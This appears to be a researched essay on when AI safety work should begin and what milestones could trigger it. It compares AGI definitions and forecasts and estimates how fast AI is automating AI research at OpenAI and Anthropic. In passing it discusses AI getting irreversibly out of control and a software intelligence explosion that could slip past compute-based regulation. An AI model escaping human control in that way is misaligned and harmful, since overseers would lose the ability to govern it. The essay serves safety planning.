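Byrnes, in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, assumes that AI could get irreversibly out of control and asks when people should work on preventing it. He calls work that people can do only at the last moment *endgame safety*. For example, nobody can check each line of an AGI's source code for dangerous bugs until that code exists, and researchers will discover other problems only while they are building the system. Byrnes thinks everyone accepts that this work is necessary, but he objects to the conclusion that most safety work should wait until the endgame because researchers will know so much more by then.

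Byrnes agrees that future researchers will know more, but argues that they will also be in a race. If they don't deploy their system soon, someone less careful probably will. They won't be able to make up the time by hiring, because some work takes years however many people do it, and a field that expands quickly has to take on people who need training. His examples of slow work are basic conceptual research, building complicated software tools, and persuading other scientists. He notes that evolution and plate tectonics seem to have won general acceptance only after some of their opponents died.

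Early results can also influence which kind of AI companies build. Once one method is close to producing AGI, a safer alternative would struggle to catch up. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a working system during the final stage of development, they might not know how to fix it. They might patch it in a way that hid the problem, or discover that they had to abandon the whole design when it was too late to start again.

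Byrnes rejects the idea of estimating how long preparation takes and how long remains before AGI, then starting when the two are equal, because nobody knows either number, or will know it until it is too late. The timing condition avoids the need for a date, but it treats the response time as known. That is reasonable for a change to a company's network settings, but for an unsolved research problem the response time is a guess, and a trigger based on a bad guess can fail however carefully people watch for it.

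Byrnes therefore agrees that people who wait for general AGI will start too late, but his argument doesn't require dangerous abilities to arrive before general AGI. It is also a reason not to wait for earlier milestones. If a line of research needs ten years, a reliable warning three years ahead comes seven years late.

Byrnes supports his claim about slow research mostly with examples and analogies, and AI might prove him wrong by doing the research faster. Several AI companies are counting on this in their plans to turn AI labour towards safety during a brief window. The rejected papers in Narayanan and Kapoor's test offer some support for Byrnes, because conceptual safety research, like the research in that test, is open-ended and hard to check. One commenter on his post agreed that safety research depends on insights that have to come one after another, but added that researchers also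 need real systems to study. The commenter thought that if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level, safety research would eventually have run out of progress to make, so some of the work can't start now.

### Deciding when to switch

"Start now" is also incomplete advice for people already working as hard as they can. A researcher who spends this year on a ten-year theoretical problem can't spend it on safeguards for next year's model. Anthropic had to stop other work when it moved product engineers to security and related teams. Money and people are limited, so whoever allocates them needs a signal for when to move them.

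Byrnes thinks people should do some safety work now and some in the endgame, and should plan for both, with no sharp line between them. But a plan for the endgame won't help much if people can't tell whether it has begun. Byrnes thinks it's unlikely that it already has, but he wants some people to prepare for that possibility.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a marker for the endgame, the point at which AI could do half of the research work that people did in 2022. The commenter worried about how much automated research would go towards safety. If three companies had the best models and one of them concentrated on safety, perhaps a third of the automated research would be safety research. If five more companies with little interest in safety caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to about an eighth. These rough fractions assume that every company does the same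 amount of research. The commenter inferred that an earlier endgame might be better. Byrnes disputes this in general, because he wants those years for work that can proceed now. The marker is useful whether or not an earlier endgame would be better, because it identifies when AI labour could first be redirected towards safety.

Early work also means a trigger can come later and still be useful. In the earlier example of the timing condition, the milestone had to come at least 16 months before the danger, to allow four months for recognition delay and 12 for the response. If people had already done nine months of the response by drafting the rules, building the tools and training the staff, the milestone could come as little as seven months ahead. That preparation would not shorten the recognition delay, and someone would also have to build the means of noticing that AI had reached the milestone.

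## What the general AGI definitions require and when they would be met

A general AGI milestone can serve as a trigger only if people know what would count as meeting it and who would decide whether it had been met. METR has collected definitions going back to 1997, when one writer described AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can work in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Most definitions in use today are more exact, and forecasts of when AI will meet them range from 2027 to 2050.

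### What each definition requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This standard is lenient in that AI could meet it while remaining worse than people at a large minority of jobs. But it is stricter than a standard that covers only office work, because it includes physical jobs such as nursing, building and cooking. The charter doesn't specify a test or who would judge the results. Anyone using the definition as a trigger would have to add both, and would depend on AI companies for much of the evidence.

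Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two AGI questions that come with tests and judges. The easier one concerns "weakly general AI". In an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell which is which, at the level of the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot contest;
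- score at least 90 percent on a tough set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

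The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of four specialist programs. It must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question. A developer can satisfy the question with a demonstration or a credible statement that its system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, the system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it. Given written instructions and a suitable robot body, it has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It also has to score 90 percent on interview-level programming problems, counting only its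 first answer, and average 90 percent on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that Metaculus had dropped the minimum for each subject by March 2026, which makes the definition slightly easier to meet. The three-person committee can rule on this question too.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when more than half of them will agree that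 such a system exists.

High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, is the strictest of these milestones because it covers every task except those where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents consider only whether machines could do the work. AI Impacts uses the definition to compare researchers' expectations, so anyone who wanted to use it as a trigger would have to appoint someone to decide when it had been met.

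### The latest forecasts

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project publishes forecasts for automated AI research that are useful for comparison. It defines an *automated coder* as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier.

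In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on a later stage in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the *superhuman AI researcher*. At this stage, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also forecast their own general milestone, *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

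| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Probably during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
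| First general AI system | Metaculus | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | 2047 | Late 2023 |
| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Single years are medians. OpenAI's definition has no row because none of these forecasters uses it.

The Metaculus dates have moved a long way since July 2026, when they were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. They are also very uncertain. The middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first milestone and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. September 2026 had already passed when Metaculus published these ranges in late October. Some forecasters may think that a system has met the definition of weakly general AI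 but nobody has ruled on it yet, or they may not have updated old predictions.

A third Metaculus question is how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent system will arrive. The median is 28 months, which counted from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the harder AGI question. Still, the October 2025 forecasts gave the same order, with superintelligence in July 2030 and the first general AI system in June 2033. Forecasters seem to expect that AI could be superintelligent and still fail the harder definition, presumably because that definition requires assembling the model Ferrari.

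A trigger based on the easier definition, weakly general AI, could be early enough if the danger began only with superintelligence. The 28-month lead is longer than the recognition delay and response time in the earlier example, which total 16 months. But the same forecast gives a 25% chance that the lead is less than eight and a half months.

The expert panel's date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. If that happens, the experts gave a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). It passes 50 percent somewhere between those dates, though combining medians from separate questions is only a rough method.

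The panel may be too cautious. In the same survey, experts forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The November forecasts have the opposite weakness, because they depend heavily on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam,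 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines doing every task. AI Impacts also asked in that survey when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. So the difference between 2030 and 2050 in the table comes from both disagreement about AI and differences in the questions.

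### Why the last ability sets the date

If a definition requires every one of a set of abilities, AI meets it on the day it gains the last one, however early it gained the others. Suppose a definition requires ten abilities, each with a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and suppose they arrive independently of each other. The chance that AI has all ten by then is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent. For the whole set to be 90 percent likely, each ability would have to be about 99 percent likely. If the definition required only six of the ten, the chance of meeting it by 2035 would be above 99 percent. This is why the word "most" in OpenAI's definition matters so much, and why the expert panel's "every" occupation pushes its date back.

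The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the chance that each ability is still missing halves every year. The full set of ten becomes more likely than not when each ability has about a 93 percent chance of being present (0.933^10 ≈ 0.5) and so a 6.7 percent chance of being missing. Going from 50 percent to 6.7 percent takes 2.9 halvings, so each ability passes the 50 percent mark nearly three years before the set does. In the earlier example, a three-year delay would be more than twice as long as the 16-month lead.

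Real abilities are not independent, because one advance in training can improve many of them. If all ten always arrived together, the chance in the example would be 90 percent instead of 35. The real figure is probably in between, and it depends on whether the important skills arrive together, which is also the issue behind Kokotajlo's dilemma.

In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' harder question about the first general AI system, which has to pass a similar test and meet three other criteria, was June 2033. This suggests that forecasters expected the other criteria to add about four years. The comparison isn't exact, because far fewer people made forecasts for the Turing test question and its rules differ a little.

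People can't easily predict which required ability will come last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in a 2023 post that the Turing test was the hardest part of the easier question, because it is the only part where opponents try to make the AI fail. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead bet against that happening because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that one unified system must do everything. If the trader is right, a 1984 video game could determine when people change their AI safety strategy, even though exploring its 24 rooms has no obvious connection to whether AI can plan a cyberattack or do AI research.

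Progress may also be slowest at the end. A forecaster commenting on Astral Codex Ten said he expected gradual job automation based on his sense that getting most of the way is much easier than getting all of it. He called this intuition a "vibe", but it fits a definition like high-level machine intelligence, where the remaining tasks would be the ones hardest for AI.

### Definitions that wait for the economy

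Narayanan and Kapoor's point that economic definitions can't be met until AI is widely adopted applies most strongly to the definition in OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft. According to The Decoder, citing reporting by The Information, the agreement defined AGI as AI that both outperforms humans at most commercially valuable work and generates around $100 billion or more in returns for early investors. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

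Both conditions have to hold, so the definition is met only when the later one is. AI could become capable of most commercial work several years before the financial condition was met, and someone using the agreement as a trigger would get no warning in that time. The clause may also no longer exist, since AgentWiki's *AGI Definition* links to an April 2026 post by the programmer Simon Willison on the "now deceased" AGI clause. Two companies can renegotiate a definition in a private contract whenever they both want to, which makes it a poor trigger for anyone else.

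The expert panel's definition has a milder version of this problem because it requires a system to be on sale and fairly cheap. If a company kept its best model for its own research, the model wouldn't count however good it was, and neither would one that cost ten times as much as the people it could replace. Kokotajlo's million-dollar-a-day political strategist would also fail the cost condition. Metaculus does not require a commercial release, but the developer must describe the system publicly in a talk, paper or press release.

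### Loose definitions and early claims

People who use a loose definition can announce AGI years before others accept it. Matuschak reasonably called GPT-4, released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it matched or beat a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. Google DeepMind has proposed five levels of AGI, and the lowest, "Emerging", requires AI only to match unskilled people. By that standard, AI may have reached AGI some time ago.

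Some people have claimed that AGI arrived with o3 in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, and others have disputed each claim. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve, when it ran with context-management software that OpenAI had designed. It scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up, which allows a fair comparison with other models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the label.

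Two people who had agreed to change their plans "when AGI arrives" could therefore have done so more than a year apart, one after o3 and the other after Astra, and a third could still be waiting. Disputes like these lengthen the recognition delay in the timing condition. They also make false alarms more likely, and people who hear several premature announcements may ignore a correct one.

Forecasts without definitions have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade such predictions, examines the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions publicly, and of the previous year's ten he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them to be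 met. But he can't apply this rule to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November 2026. The expert panel had given AGI only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Legg may expect much faster AI progress than the panel does, or he may be using an easier standard for AGI, and the percentages alone don't show which.

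Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, called AGI "a term of hype" and proposed a replacement for the Turing test, which he thinks can't reliably detect AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test defunct. Both Metaculus questions still include a Turing test. A better test could reduce disputes about whether AI has met a definition, but AI would not meet the definition any sooner if it still required the ability that AI develops last.

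### Reasons to keep a general milestone

A general milestone can still be a useful backstop, because people who watch only for listed dangers get no warning of any others. Karnofsky's proposal had six capabilities, and a longer list would still leave something out. By the time AI can do nearly everything people can, it can presumably also do whatever the list missed. The backstop works only for unlisted dangers that need many abilities at once. A danger that needs only a few is likely to arrive well before the general milestone.

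People can use both general and risk-linked milestones by agreeing to act on whichever is met first. If ten risk-linked milestones each have a 10 percent chance of being met by a given year, independently of each other, the chance that at least one has been met is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A rule that requires any one of them therefore tends to trigger earlier than a rule that requires all of them. It also produces more false alarms, because one faulty test out of ten is enough to trigger it. Including the general milestone adds little to that problem, since it will usually be the last one met.

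Broad milestones are also harder to meet by training for the test. A company can raise a model's score on a narrow test by training it on similar problems, without giving it the underlying skill. Metaculus tried to prevent this by limiting SAT papers in the training data. Training for the test in every non-physical occupation would be much harder, and a company that managed it would have come close to building what the definition describes.

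That advantage is smaller for the Metaculus questions, which each come down to four tests. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a Manifold market with little money behind it, gave a 76 percent chance that the AI that satisfies the harder question won't deserve the name AGI. Its creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities might still pass. So even a demanding set of tests can be met late, because it requires a robot to build a model car, and still be met by a system that can do little else of importance.

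General milestones also have long forecasting records. Anthony posted the easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), in January 2020, and about 1,800 people have forecast it. The AI Futures Project published the model behind its automated-coder dates only around the start of 2026. A long record lets people see how expectations have changed and how wrong they have been. At one time the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. By the end of October 2025 it was October 2027. In the June 2026 forecast it was June 2028, and it then moved back to September 2027.

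Those changes may come from different people answering as much as from forecasters changing their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters for this reason. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

A record like this also allows a trigger based on the forecast instead of the event. Someone who needs 16 months could agree to act as soon as the median date for weakly general AI is less than 16 months away. In late October 2026 it was about ten months away, so that person would already have acted. But forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Anyone who followed this rule when the median was October 2025 would have changed course for a milestone that forecasters now expect about two years after that date.

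## Whether automated AI research comes before general AGI

Many people who want an earlier trigger than general AGI suggest automated AI research. Forecasters mostly expect automated AI research before AI meets the strict definitions of general AGI, but at about the same time as it meets the loosest one. The order depends on how much of the research AI has to do to count as automating it, and on whether some part of the research is harder for AI than most other jobs.

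### Why AI research might come first

AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. They read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and AI can attempt all of this without a robot body. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra contrasts AI research with AI production, which covers the chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She expects AI to take over research first. The systems that automated research produced would then need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and running factories. If she is right, automated research will help bring about any general milestone that includes physical work.

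Some of the work is also easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) ("SWE" means software engineering) explains that this helps AI in two ways. Developers can reward correct answers automatically during training, which helps the AI learn. Later, the AI can write its own tests, run them on its work and keep fixing whatever fails, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project.

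In that post, an employee of an AI safety organisation reports giving AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task whose results were just as easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

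So being easy to check is not enough, and most AI research isn't easy to check anyway. Researchers often need expensive training runs to find out whether an idea works, or good judgement to design the experiment. The easily checked parts include turning a precise specification into fast code, building internal tools and running cheap experiments with prompts. Benchmarks are also biased towards tasks that are easy to check. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's measurements use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a task was done well.

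Automated research is also dangerous because it would speed up whatever came next. Suppose people choose a milestone that should come 24 months before some danger at today's pace. If automated research doubles the pace, the danger arrives after 12 months, but recognition and response still take the 16 months from the earlier example. Automated research could also make AI harder to regulate, according to Eth and Davidson (2025) in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought). Most proposals for governing AI track computing hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If progress came from better software running on the same chips, regulators would have to monitor companies' research and the models they use internally.

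### What counts as automated AI research

Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation, based on what would happen if humans, or the machines, stopped taking part:

- *Adequacy*: AI could make some progress without any humans, however slowly.
- *Parity*: losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the humans.
- *Supremacy*: progress would be faster without the humans.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because tractors don't plant fields on their own. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner only hinders a computer. For AI research, Cotra guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She thought adequacy might already have arrived unnoticed, because no company would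 hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

Her test for full automation of AI research is to imagine that the leading AI company fired all its technical staff. The research counts as fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. This threshold is somewhat beyond parity, and she calls the figure "pretty arbitrary". No company is likely to fire its staff to run the test, so anyone using it as a trigger would have to estimate the result from other evidence.

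Forethought's version, which Eth and Davidson call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), is AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is a less demanding milestone because it requires parity only in software engineering, and people could still decide what to research.

OpenAI's two goals are an "automated research intern" and an automated AI researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company said it had built the intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build the automated researcher by March 2028. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, gave only a 43 percent chance that the September announcement satisfied a stricter version of the intern goal, because that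 version requires the system to be autonomous.

OpenAI's safety framework also covers AI that improves itself. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the April 2025 version warned this could cause a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D". In that version, a model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can do all the research itself, or when developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

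Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, a question very close to the High test. The newest model was the choice of 27 of them. This suggests that OpenAI is near the High level or past it, but choosing one model over one engineer is much weaker evidence than choosing AI over every engineer, which the automated coder requires.

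Google DeepMind's framework has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. FutureSearch reports that the company listed both levels as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model, and estimates about a 31 percent chance that the company will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027.

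Some of these definitions concern how much of the work AI can do, and others concern how fast research goes. Farming shows that machines can make people many times more productive while people remain indispensable. A company's research could therefore speed up a great deal before AI reached adequacy, and someone waiting for AI to replace researchers would miss the speedup. Anthropic's own acceleration threshold is based on speed.

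### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson explain that companies can improve AI by using more computing power or by improving the software, which includes the model's design, training method, data and the tools around it. If AI did the software research, each improvement would produce better automated researchers and let the company run more of them on the same chips. Eth and Davidson expect that a company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

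But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Suppose that doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three-quarters of the time (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). Successive doublings might then take 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the times grow from 6 months to 9 and then 13.5. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

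Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, between 2012 and 2017 the computing power needed to run an image-recognition model at a given level of performance fell to one-eighteenth, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In their model, this means that progress would keep accelerating after AI research is fully automated, even without new chips, and companies might get dramatically more advanced AI within months. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

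Some of the improvement in those years must have come from growth in the computing power available for experiments, so AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips might achieve less than the historical record implies. Eth and Davidson treat limited computing power as one of two main obstacles. The other is that training each new generation of AI could take months. They think workarounds are plausible, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

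### Cotra's estimate of the labour speed-up

In November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Cotra (2026) asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce that result. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see its unredacted version.

She starts by treating the capability of AI as a product:

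capability = training compute × algorithmic gains

Training compute is the computing power a company uses to train a model, and algorithmic gains let the same chips do more. Their effects multiply, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms therefore have to provide all the extra speed. If algorithms normally account for a share *a* of progress, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast, which is three times as fast if *a* is one-half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

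Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^*w* × experiment compute^(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the weight on labour. She gives the two inputs equal weight, so *w* is 0.5. If experiment compute grows as usual, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times (2² = 4, 3² = 9).

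Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of fast progress, she puts the labour speed-up at perhaps 10 times. This is more like each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside than each having the output of a team of ten. She thinks Anthropic could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

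Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's figure. This is weak support, since the staff can't observe how fast they would have worked without the models. Cotra says that substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

The weight on labour has a large effect on the result, as the table shows before any adjustment for harder ideas.

| Weight on labour (*w*) | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Labour speed-up if algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
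|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiment compute, although the labour needed rises as the shortage grows. If each idea took a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour alone could not double the pace.

The result also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If algorithms account for half of normal progress and AI caused half of the speed-up, AI would need to have made algorithms improve twice as fast and labour four times as fast. If AI caused a quarter of the speed-up, labour would be only 2.25 times as fast. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with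 its competitors. METR judged that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

### What OpenAI measured

In an update on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

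Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent that involved launching them, and 25 percent that involved writing code for inference (running finished models for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

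OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This effect could be large. For example, if agents did only monitoring and inference code, and their success rates stayed at 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for inference code, increasing monitoring from 20 to 60 percent of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 57 percent. OpenAI also said in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which could hide some improvement.

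People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) quotes one researcher who had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

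OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, separately, 30 percent of its computing power. These answers give a rough check on how much agents speed up labour. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is about as productive as the full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). With Cotra's equal weights, the computing answer implies about 1.4 times (1 / 0.7). OpenAI did not draw this inference, and the evidence is soft because the question was hypothetical and some staff may value their colleagues for reasons other than three months' output. But both estimates are far below 10.

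OpenAI's capability trend points the same way. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch reports for the whole field since late 2024. If AI caused all of the difference, Cotra's method would give a labour speed-up of 1.6 to 1.8 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The comparison is loose because the periods differ and OpenAI says its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original. An average since August 2025 would also hide any sharp acceleration in recent months.

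Anthropic may have pulled far ahead, or the two companies may be measuring different things. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, which presumably slowed its progress.

### Whether research has a bottleneck

Naam's main objection is that AI is less reliable in practice than on benchmarks. He calculates that on real work, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

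A tool that fails often can still save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time has an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.54³ ≈ 0.84). More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at busy times. But attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent, and someone has to check which one succeeded. For the open-ended parts of research, checking can be as hard as doing the work. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that AI is far from replacing researchers, but weaker evidence that it isn't speeding them up.

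Computing power could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. If agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, it can't test most of them right away.

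Better judgement could get round this, because a researcher who chooses the right experiments needs fewer of them. A Redwood Research author thinks AI's judgement is still poor and is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to complete tasks. At the current rate, AI that uses expensive computing power more efficiently than the best human experts seems to the author at least several years away. But the author also thinks much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which AI with the speed of a machine and the taste of an average engineer could accelerate a great deal. The author puts the probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

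AI companies probably hold the best evidence on bottlenecks. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders can compare that conclusion only with OpenAI's data, which look less dramatic.

### What could change the order

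Partial automation of AI research has already come before general AGI under any strict definition. Agents do nearly half of OpenAI's short research tasks without help, while AI still falls short of the expert panel's definition and of high-level machine intelligence. It is much less certain that full automation will also come first, because several things could make general AGI arrive sooner or make the two arrive close together.

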